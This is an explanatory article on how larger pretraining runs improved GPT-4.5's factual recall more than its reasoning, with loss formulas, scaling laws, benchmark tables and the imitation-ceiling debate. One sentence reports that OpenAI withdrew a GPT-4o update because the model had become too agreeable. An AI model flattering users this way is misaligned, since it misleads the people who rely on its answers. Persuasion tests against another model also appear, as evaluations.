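# Knowledge breadth versus reasoning depth in gains from larger pretraining runs

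## Pretraining, reasoning training and the tests of knowledge and reasoning

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports that the model answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for the earlier GPT-4o. It also reports that GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on a mathematics competition, while o3-mini, a smaller model with extra training in reasoning, scored 87.3%. Researchers have explained this gap between knowledge and reasoning in several ways.

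### Next-token prediction and pretraining loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network, to make that token more probable in future. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, which yields one token. The base model is the model at the end of pretraining.

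Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. For T predicted tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". In an example with invented numbers, a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.20 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 1.61 and 3.91, and the loss is their average, 2.84. A better model that gave "chocolate" 0.04 would have a loss of 2.61, and a model that predicted the sentence perfectly would have a loss of zero.

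Log-perplexity and cross-entropy loss are other names for the same quantity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, about 17 in the first case, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. Prediction is also a form of compression, since a good predictor can store a text in less space by giving likely tokens short codes. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) therefore describes pretraining as training a compressor.

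Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, point out that the pretraining losses of models trained on different data are not comparable, because each is an average over a different body of text. Source code, for instance, is more repetitive than conversation. To compare such models, researchers score them all on the same held-out set. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that OpenAI's published loss figures come from a fixed sample of the company's own code.

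### Training compute and the loss power law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run uses. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the standard estimate. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much again. Over D training tokens the total is therefore

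C ≈ 6 × N × D

For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this formula gives about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. For a mixture of experts, a network in which each token uses only some of the parameters, N counts only the parameters in use. Outsiders can rarely calculate training compute for the leading commercial models because developers don't publish the inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, omitted both the model's size and its training compute.

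Performance also depends on how a developer divides compute between model size and training data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) built Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the training tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. They concluded from more than 400 smaller training runs that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on more tokens, because each answer then costs less to produce.

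Loss falls with compute along a power law. In the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues it fell in proportion to C^−0.050, so that ten times more compute multiplied the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. That version has no floor, although loss on real text must have one, because nobody can predict every next word of a text with certainty. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore wrote the law as

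L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which they identify with the entropy of natural text. The second term is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for finite training data. If a developer always splits the compute C optimally between parameters and data, both penalties shrink at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) derives that the loss above E then falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

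Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fit of this equation was faulty because the fitting program had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and obtained E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With those exponents, the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.18, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. The table below shows the values their equation gives when parameters and tokens are increased from Chinchilla's by the same factor. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next tokens.

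| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor | Typical probability of the actual token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.97 | 0.157 | 13.9% |
| Ten times more | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.92 | 0.104 | 14.6% |
| A hundred times more | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.89 | 0.069 | 15.2% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 1.82 | 0 | 16.2% |

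A tenfold increase thus lowers the loss by about 0.05, or less than 3% of the total. The exact level is uncertain because the standard error on the floor alone is 0.03 and the fit used only models with up to about 16 billion parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local empirical models, with slopes that differ between settings. They can still be very accurate within one developer's setup. OpenAI fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and, shortly after the GPT-4 run began, used it to predict the final loss closely.

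Loss is an average over tokens, so a token that completes a stock phrase counts for as much as the digit that settles a calculation. A small change in the average can hide a large change on a few tokens that matter, and a 3% fall in loss therefore can't be read as a 3% better model. The exam results in OpenAI's GPT-4 report give an idea of how unevenly skills can improve. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score on a simulated bar exam rose from about the 10th percentile of human candidates to about the 90th, while the rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, stayed below the 5th. OpenAI could predict the pass rate on a subset of short coding problems in advance, but conceded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

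Larger surveys also find that many tasks don't improve predictably with scale. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, moved up and down, or showed no clear trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks plateau or deteriorate while validation loss follows a smooth curve, and attributes this partly to averaging the loss over tokens.

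Other evidence suggests that loss does track ability. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even when their sizes and architectures differ, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. The two results are compatible, because two models at the same loss may match on every task even if moving both to a lower loss would help greatly with one task and hardly at all with another. The condition about data matters for GPT-4.5 in particular, since OpenAI increased compute and data together and also changed the architecture.

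### Post-training, reasoning training and chain of thought

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or carry on with a list of similar questions, because both occur in its training data. Post-training covers all training after pretraining, and much of its purpose is to turn the base model into a usable assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. OpenAI (2025) reports in the GPT-4.5 system card that it used both methods, along with newer ones that draw on data from smaller models.

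Post-training with human feedback seems to affect the style of a model's answers more than the knowledge in them. The base version of GPT-4 and the version trained with human feedback did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tried.

Reasoning training is a different kind of post-training, in which reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching correct final answers through written steps. The developer supplies problems with answers that a program can check, such as a number or code that must pass tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out worked solutions. Raschka uses the common technical name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

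A model's chain of thought is the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. For 17 × 24, these might be "17 × 20 = 340", "17 × 4 = 68" and "340 + 68 = 408". The model generates each token in a new forward pass and adds it to the input for the next, so it can use earlier results in later steps. A model can write such steps without reasoning training, as GPT-4 did in 2023 when OpenAI prompted it to while testing it on school arithmetic problems. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3-mini have had reasoning training and write out steps by default, often at great length. GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model in this sense.

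OpenAI called pretraining and reasoning two "axes of intelligence". Pretraining loss measures progress only along the pretraining axis. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. GPT-4.5 and o3-mini differ in both model size and type of training, so comparing them cannot by itself separate the two effects.

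### The tests

SimpleQA comes closest to a pure test of factual recall, meaning the ability to answer from the model's parameters without a search. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) collected 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. One question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). A second person answered each question independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers agreed. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

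Reasoning step by step helps little with questions of this kind. The first results support this, since model size made far more difference than reasoning training. Among the small models, the reasoning model o1-mini got 8.1% right and the ordinary model GPT-4o-mini got 8.6%. Among the larger models, the reasoning model o1-preview got 42.7% and GPT-4o got 38.2%.

The hallucination rate on SimpleQA, the share of questions that a model answers with a false statement, depends on both the model's knowledge and how readily it declines to answer. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, got 5.1% of the questions right and 19.6% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. GPT-4o-mini got only slightly more right, but it attempted almost every question and got 90.5% wrong. A fall in the hallucination rate is therefore good evidence of wider knowledge only if the share of correct answers also rises.

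Two features of the question set also affect comparisons. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the reference answers are faulty, so a perfect model would score somewhat below 100%. The question writers also kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. This lowers the scores of GPT-4 and closely related models, and may favor a successor that makes different mistakes. Claude models also scored low, which suggests that the questions are hard in general.

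PersonQA, OpenAI's test of publicly available facts about people, also relies almost entirely on recall. OpenAI reports accuracy and hallucination rate for it, and the same caution about declined questions applies.

GPQA tests both knowledge and reasoning. Doctoral-level specialists wrote its multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which are meant to be too hard for non-specialists, even with a search engine. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and guessing gives 25% because each question has four options. A question on organic synthesis might require a model to know what several reagents do and then follow a molecule through a sequence of reactions. The model could answer wrongly because it lacks the knowledge or because it makes a reasoning error, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

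AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong secondary-school students in the United States. Each paper has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes lucky guesses rare. Solving them requires some standard theorems but few other facts. The problems are hard because they take several steps of reasoning, each depending on the result of an earlier one. Only the final answer is scored, so a single error usually loses all credit for the problem. One more correct answer on a paper raises the score by about 7 percentage points.

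SWE-bench Verified measures practical programming with 500 reported bugs and requests from open-source Python projects. Human reviewers checked each one for clarity and fairness. The model receives the description of a bug or request, along with the project's code, and must change the code. It solves the task if the tests written for the original repair now pass and the tests that passed before still do. Familiarity with popular libraries helps, but most of the work lies in the many steps of finding the bug, working out its cause and repairing it without breaking anything else. The result also depends partly on the software around the model, which controls how it can search files and run code. OpenAI labels its own figures on this test as its best internal performance.

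Old exam papers and fixes to open-source code are public, so some may end up in pretraining data. A problem meant to test reasoning then partly tests memory. OpenAI found a minority of the exam questions it used to test GPT-4 in that model's training data. It reran each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

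## What GPT-4.5 gained over earlier models and where it fell short

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview on February 27, 2025, to developers and subscribers on ChatGPT's $200-a-month plan. The model took text and images as input and answered without first writing out a chain of thought. Fortune (2025) reported that its internal name was Orion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already announced that it would be the last model the company built by the old method of pretraining ever larger models on ever more data.

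### Size and training compute

OpenAI has not published the model's size or training compute. The usual figure, ten times the compute of GPT-4, comes partly from the company's own staff. Lockwood transcribed parts of a recorded discussion among the people who ran the training. In it, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to spread the work over several clusters of chips because no single cluster was big enough. The speakers also described a convention in which each whole number in the GPT series stands for a hundredfold increase, so half a step is a tenfold increase (√100). The system card is less clear, because OpenAI writes there that GPT-4.5 improves on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x", and efficiency would normally mean better results from the same compute.

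Converting the multiple into a number requires an estimate of GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI has not published either. Chow and Gross-Whitaker (2025), in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, worked from unconfirmed reports that GPT-4 used 280 billion parameters per token and trained on 13 trillion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D then gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Reports about the number of chips and the length of the run gave a similar result. They settled on 2.5 × 10²⁵, which would put GPT-4.5 at about 2.5 × 10²⁶.

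Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter article from the time of the release, guessed, with a warning of large error bars, that OpenAI had split the increase in compute into five times the parameters and twice the data. Applied to the reported figures for GPT-4, that means about 1.4 trillion parameters in use per token and 26 trillion training tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, both would have grown by a factor of about 3.2. Favoring parameters over data would fit a remark in Lockwood's transcript that, starting with GPT-4.5, OpenAI was in some respects "much more data bound", whereas earlier models had been limited mainly by compute.

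Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, approached the question through the hardware. It used satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona, along with other evidence, to estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, as Chow and Gross-Whitaker assume for GPT-4, the two ends of Epoch's range work out as follows:

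40,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶

100,000 chips × 165 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁶

That is between 5 and 22 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵, so a tenfold increase is plausible but far from certain.

A separate list by Epoch AI gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times as many as GPT-4, but the hardware estimate is the better guide. Epoch's figure seems to come from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch fitted curves relating compute to scores for models whose compute it knew, then used them to estimate the compute that would match a new model's results. This method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also can't show how much the compute improved GPT-4.5, because it infers the compute from how well the model did. Elsewhere, the same list groups GPT-4.5 with xAI's Grok-3, which Epoch puts at 4.6 × 10²⁶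 operations.

### Price and withdrawal

GPT-4.5 was expensive to use. Willison (2025) reports in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* that developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. That was 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices, and 5 and 2.5 times those of the reasoning model o1. Willison had the model summarize a discussion thread of 324 comments, which took 154 seconds and cost just over $2. The same number of tokens would have cost about 8 cents at GPT-4o's prices. Price is only a rough guide to a model's size, because it also reflects the seller's margin and the supply of chips, which were scarce at the time. Reasoning models also write many more tokens per answer, so comparing token prices makes them look cheaper than they are.

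When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it said it might not offer the model to developers for long. On April 14, 2025, less than seven weeks later, it announced that it would end developer access on July 14. It offered GPT-4.1 as a replacement, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* describes as similar or better on many key capabilities at a much lower cost. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT longer. Paying users could still select it in their settings in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gave June 27 as its removal date. By then OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and to GPT-5's successors.

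Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses estimates of about $200 million for pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million for post-training, but adds in a note that the true total may be closer to the $500 million Epoch estimates for xAI's Grok 4. In either case, pretraining took nearly all the money, which makes GPT-4.5 a fairly direct test of what more pretraining could achieve.

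### Two axes and the test scores

OpenAI attributed GPT-4.5's advance to pretraining, which it calls unsupervised learning, rather than to reasoning training. Its launch post said that pretraining improves a model's picture of the world and its intuition, while reasoning training equips it for complex problems in science, mathematics and logic. On this account, GPT-4.5 should know more than o3-mini but do worse on hard problems. Altman warned users that it "won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI expected the two kinds of training to complement each other, with larger pretrained models providing a stronger foundation for later reasoning training.

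The table below gives the scores in percent. The o3-mini scores are for its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI's launch table had no results for o1 on GPQA, AIME or SWE-bench Verified, so those three figures come from the GPT-4.1 announcement. The unanswered share is 100% minus the shares of correct and false answers.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correct | 62.5 | 38.2 | 47 | 15 |
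| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 37.1 | 61.8 | 44 | 80.3 |
| SimpleQA, unanswered | 0.4 | 0 | 9 | 4.7 |
| PersonQA, correct | 78 | 28 | 55 | – |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 19 | 52 | 20 | – |
| GPQA | 71.4 | 53.6 | 75.7 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 9.3 | 74.3 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.0 | 30.7 | 41.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 outperformed every other model on factual recall but trailed the reasoning models on everything else. Its score on the AIME, a math exam, is equivalent to 5.5 correct answers out of 15, compared with 1.4 for GPT-4o and 13.1 for o3-mini.

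GPT-4.5 still improved on GPT-4o in every row, so the axes are not fully independent. It closed 68% of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini on GPQA, 35% on AIME and 24% on SWE-bench Verified. Of the three, GPQA depends the most on specialist knowledge, so this order is roughly what OpenAI's account predicts. Whether the rise from 9.3% to 36.7% on AIME, a mathematics competition, should count as a small gain is disputed.

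The table compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, though, not with the original GPT-4, which had a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute. OpenAI spent the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 improving its models, and Chow and Gross-Whitaker blame much of the disappointment over GPT-4.5 on the many models released in that time. Epoch estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, again apparently based on benchmark scores. If that is right, GPT-4.5 used six or seven times as much compute as GPT-4o. The table therefore understates the gains from the full tenfold increase, and the gains it does show also reflect any changes in data, architecture and post-training.

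Some of the gaps also depend on how OpenAI ran the tests. When it published scores for the same models again in April, o3-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified had dropped from 61.0% to 49.3% while GPT-4.5's stayed at 38.0%, which halved the gap between them. The prompts and tools around the model strongly affect scores on this test and may account for the change. On GPQA, GPT-4o dropped from 53.6% to 46.0%. OpenAI said that the method used to extract the final answer from GPT-4o's response can shift its score by about that much. Only the gap in mathematics stayed the same, with o3-mini about 51 points ahead on AIME in both sets of results.

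Contamination is unlikely to explain GPT-4.5's gain in mathematics. According to Willison, its training data appeared to end in October 2023, like GPT-4o's, and the 2024 AIME took place the following winter. Later post-training data could still have included the problems, but the main body of text could not. GPT-4.1's data ran to June 2024, so it could have included them. GPT-4.1 scored 48.1% on the exam, and GPT-4.1 mini, which cost less than a hundredth as much per input token as GPT-4.5, scored 49.6%. Neither is a reasoning model. Their advantage over GPT-4.5 may come partly from having seen the problems and partly from better data or post-training. GPT-4.5 scored higher than both on GPQA, at 69.5% compared with 66.3% and 65.0%.

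GPT-4.5's weakness in programming varied by benchmark. SWE-Lancer consists of real freelance jobs, and a model earns the fee the client paid if its work passes. Some jobs involve writing code, and others involve choosing the best of several proposals. GPT-4.5 earned $186,125 out of a possible $500,800, compared with $138,750 for GPT-4o and only $89,625 for o3-mini, despite o3-mini's strength on SWE-bench Verified. Much of the difference may come from the proposal jobs. OpenAI reports that GPT-4.5 solved 44% of those and 20% of the coding jobs.

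The system card includes two biology tests that allow a comparison between knowledge and reasoning within one subject. On a multiple-choice test of know-how that is obscure to anyone outside the field, GPT-4.5 scored 72%, level with deep research, OpenAI's agent for long research tasks. In the other test, models were given a description of failed laboratory results and had to correct serious errors inserted into published protocols. GPT-4.5 scored 18%, compared with about 24% for o1 and 28% for deep research. The contrast fits the general pattern of larger gains in knowledge than in reasoning, although the second test has only 108 questions, and its written-answer format may account for some of the difference.

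METR, an organization that tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own, examined an earlier version of GPT-4.5. It placed the model between GPT-4o and o1 and estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 30 minutes half the time. OpenAI concluded in the system card that GPT-4.5 added no frontier capabilities beyond those of its reasoning models.

### Factual recall and the hallucination rate

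OpenAI presented GPT-4.5's lower hallucination rate as a gain in reliability. Readers can tell from the SimpleQA scores whether the drop came from wider knowledge or from declining more questions.

GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and 37.1% falsely, so it declined only 0.4%, or about 17 out of 4,326. GPT-4o's two figures add up to 100%, so it practically never declined either. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the share of false answers fell by 24.7 percentage points and the share of correct answers rose by 24.3, which accounts for all but 0.4 points of the fall. GPT-4.5 hallucinated less on this test because it had learned more facts, and it hardly declined more often. It still gave a false answer to nearly every question it could not answer correctly.

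The reasoning model o1 left about 9% of the questions unanswered, since its correct and false answers add up to 91%. Willison judged that GPT-4.5's hallucination rate of 37.1% was not much better than o1's 44%, and he was right about the share of false answers. But GPT-4.5 also led by 15.5 points in correct answers, more than twice the gap in hallucination rates. If o1 had answered the remaining questions and got them all wrong, its hallucination rate would have been 53%. Counting only the questions each model tried to answer, GPT-4.5 was wrong 37% of the time and o1 48%.

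PersonQA shows the same difference in behavior more sharply. GPT-4.5's accuracy was 78% and o1's only 55%, but their hallucination rates were almost equal, at 19% and 20%. If both figures are shares of all the questions, o1 gave no definite answer to 25% of them and GPT-4.5 to only 3%. The system card is ambiguous about this, because it also describes the test as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. Either way, GPT-4.5's greater knowledge limited false statements little more than o1's caution did.

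If the training data for GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o ended in the same month, as Willison believed, newer data can't explain GPT-4.5's advantage. GPT-4.5 then either retained more of the text available by that date or was trained on more of it. OpenAI increased both the size of the model and the amount of data, so these results don't show how much each contributed. Reasoning training is unlikely to be responsible, because o3-mini had plenty of it and answered only 15% of SimpleQA questions correctly.

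### Tone and writing

Many people who used GPT-4.5 praised its manner more than its knowledge. Altman said it was the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person. In an example from the launch post, a user writes that they are going through a tough time after failing a test. GPT-4.5 offers a few words of sympathy and asks whether they want to talk about it or would prefer a distraction. A second response, in the style of earlier models, is a numbered list of six pieces of advice.

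OpenAI measured such preferences by showing human testers answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The testers preferred GPT-4.5 for 56.8%, 57.0% and 63.2% of the queries in three categories, with the highest figure for professional questions. These are modest majorities. On the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, a 57% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 49 points and 63.2% to about 94:

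400 × log₁₀(0.632 / 0.368) ≈ 94

*On GPT-4.5*, by thezvi, quotes the AI commentator Nathan Labenz, who thought the professional figure impressive because, by his account, the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 only 70 to 30. In reply, thezvi said that the improvements were subtle and that an option to call two answers about equal would have made the results more informative. Both models may answer a simple question equally well, and forcing a choice between them then only adds noise.

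Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had access to the model for a few days before its release, came to a similar view. He found everything "a little bit better", but had as much trouble finding prompts that clearly showed the improvement as he once had when comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. He didn't expect progress in mathematics or code, where reasoning training matters most, and looked instead at humor, writing and general knowledge.

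Karpathy then posted answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o to five prompts, without saying which model had written which, and asked his readers to vote. GPT-4o won four of the five rounds. Some admirers of GPT-4.5 concluded that most voters have poor taste. When thezvi reviewed the answers, he agreed with the majority in all but one round, and in several rounds he found both answers bad.

Five prompts are too few to establish which model people prefer. If GPT-4.5 had a 57% chance of winning each round, in line with OpenAI's lower preference figures, it would still lose at least four of the five about 11% of the time. The poll is therefore compatible with a small real advantage, but not with the large and obvious one that some users described. Karpathy said afterwards that informal trials like this might be misleading, because the samples are small and people tend to see what they expect.

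*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which participants held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then decided which was the person. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had instructed it to play a particular kind of person. Without that instruction, they picked GPT-4.5 36% of the time and GPT-4o 21%, so the instruction made more difference than the change of model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used much less training compute, reached 56% with the same instruction.

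OpenAI's tests of persuasion also suggest some gain in social skill. In one game, a model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without GPT-4o guessing the word. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time and deep research 24%. In another game, GPT-4.5 had to persuade GPT-4o to give it some of an imaginary $100. It got money in 57% of conversations, more often than any other model, partly because it tended to ask for only two or three dollars. Both games tested persuasion of another language model, so the results may not apply to people.

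None of this can be credited to scale alone, because tone also depends on post-training. OpenAI says that new post-training methods improved GPT-4.5's grasp of nuance and its natural conversation, the same qualities that users noticed. Tone can also change without new pretraining. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and then withdrew it because the model had become too agreeable. In January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing only the standing instructions the model receives before each chat. A fair test would give a large and a small base model the same post-training and compare their answers, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

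In the recorded discussion of the training run, OpenAI's researchers credited pretraining with some of the improvement, saying that a slightly lower loss had given the model more common sense and knowledge and a better understanding of nuance and context. They could predict the loss, but not which of these qualities it would bring. The test scores support the claim about knowledge much better than the claim about nuance.

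### Earlier evidence from Gopher and BIG-bench

Researchers knew well before GPT-4.5 that scale improves some abilities more than others. In December 2021, *Scaling Language Models*, by Rae and colleagues at DeepMind, described Gopher, the 280-billion-parameter model that Chinchilla later outperformed. The team trained models of different sizes on the same amount of text and compared them on a wide range of tasks. Larger size helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognizing toxic language, and less with logical and mathematical reasoning.

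The Gopher study is in some ways a cleaner test than GPT-4.5. Its largest model had about 40 times the parameters of the next largest, and the models shared their training data and much of their design. The models compared were all base models, so differences in post-training could not have produced the pattern. But Rae and colleagues held the amount of text fixed, so their result shows the effect of adding parameters and provides little evidence about the effect of adding data.

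In *Beyond the Imitation Game*, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) tested models from several families, with millions to hundreds of billions of parameters, on BIG-bench. This benchmark contains more than 200 tasks contributed by hundreds of researchers. Tasks that improved smoothly and predictably with model size tended to draw heavily on knowledge or memorization. Other tasks showed almost no progress until the models reached a certain size and then improved abruptly. These often involved several steps or components, though some had scoring rules that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer.

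The two studies support different expectations about larger models. The Gopher results suggest that reasoning gains less from each increase in size. The BIG-bench results allow for a long delay followed by rapid progress, in which case a low score at one size would not reliably predict the score at the next. GPT-4.5's results on AIME fit either pattern, because comparing two models cannot show the shape of the curve.

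## The view that human text sets a ceiling on reasoning

GPT-4.5 learned mostly from human-written text. One explanation of its uneven gains, called the imitation ceiling, is that a model trained to predict human text cannot surpass the abilities shown in that text. Silver and Sutton (2025) prominently made this claim in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, about two months after GPT-4.5 came out. Both are known for their work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

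Silver and Sutton accept that imitation reproduces many human abilities "to a competent level", but argue that it probably can't produce superhuman ability across many important subjects. In mathematics, programming and science, they write, developers have already used most of the text that could improve a strong model, or soon will. Theorems that nobody has proved are not in the text. Human ratings don't remove the limit, because raters can't reward a strategy whose merits they fail to see. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton expect a model that can't run them to become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

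Their main contrasting example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes proofs in a formal language. It began with about 100,000 human proofs, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a formal proving system, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found his own lab, Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*).

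Sutton goes further in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, arguing that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen in the world. He says their training gives them no goal, and therefore no standard for judging whether a response is right or wrong. Patel objects that models have reached gold-medal level at the math Olympiad. Sutton replies that mathematics is different, because working out the consequences of assumptions is closer to computation, and a model can have the goal of finding a proof. This exception covers the result that most needs explaining, since GPT-4.5 trailed o3-mini by more in mathematics than on any other test.

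TechTalks' *Was GPT-4.5 a failure?* (2025) attributes GPT-4.5's diminishing returns to the limits of training on internet text. It quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who told a conference in 2024 that pretraining in its familiar form would end because "there's only one internet". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) makes the milder claim that models can pass the human level, but learn more slowly near the top of the human range, where they run out of techniques to copy. It compares this to a country that grows fast while it catches up with richer ones and slowly once it has.

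The strongest version of this view would explain why larger pretraining runs broaden a model's knowledge without deepening its reasoning. Facts are scattered across the writing of millions of people, so a larger model trained on more text can learn more than any one of them knows. A proof or a software repair usually comes from one person or a small team, and no document contains reasoning that its writers didn't do. Next-token prediction doesn't reward a model for reasoning further than they did. Knowledge should therefore keep growing with scale after reasoning has stopped improving.

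### Entropy, divergence and the best possible model

The mathematical case rests on splitting the pretraining loss into two parts. Let p(y | x) be the probability that token y follows the text x in human writing, and q(y | x) the probability that the model gives it. For a given x, the expected loss is

L = −Σ p(y | x) ln q(y | x)

Adding and subtracting the same sum with ln p in place of ln q gives

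L = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of human text, the uncertainty that remains even for a reader who knows the true probabilities. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. Training can't change the entropy, so it can only shrink the divergence. In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the floor E corresponds to the entropy, averaged over texts, and the two penalties correspond to the divergence.

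A model that reached the lowest possible loss would reproduce the distribution of human writing, including its mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the people who write "17 × 24 =" continue with the correct answer, 408, and 20% with 398. A model that matches these shares has an expected loss of 0.50. A model that gives 99% to 408 and 1% to 398 is better at arithmetic, but its loss is 0.93, and further training would push it back towards 80%.

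Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a general version of this limit. They suppose that k people, whom they call experts, answer the same questions and contribute equally to the training data. The model with the lowest loss then gives each answer the average of the experts' probabilities:

f(y | x) = (f₁(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)) / k

If the model picks its answers at random in these proportions, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, and at least one expert scores at least that high. This would still be true with unlimited data and a network that can represent any function.

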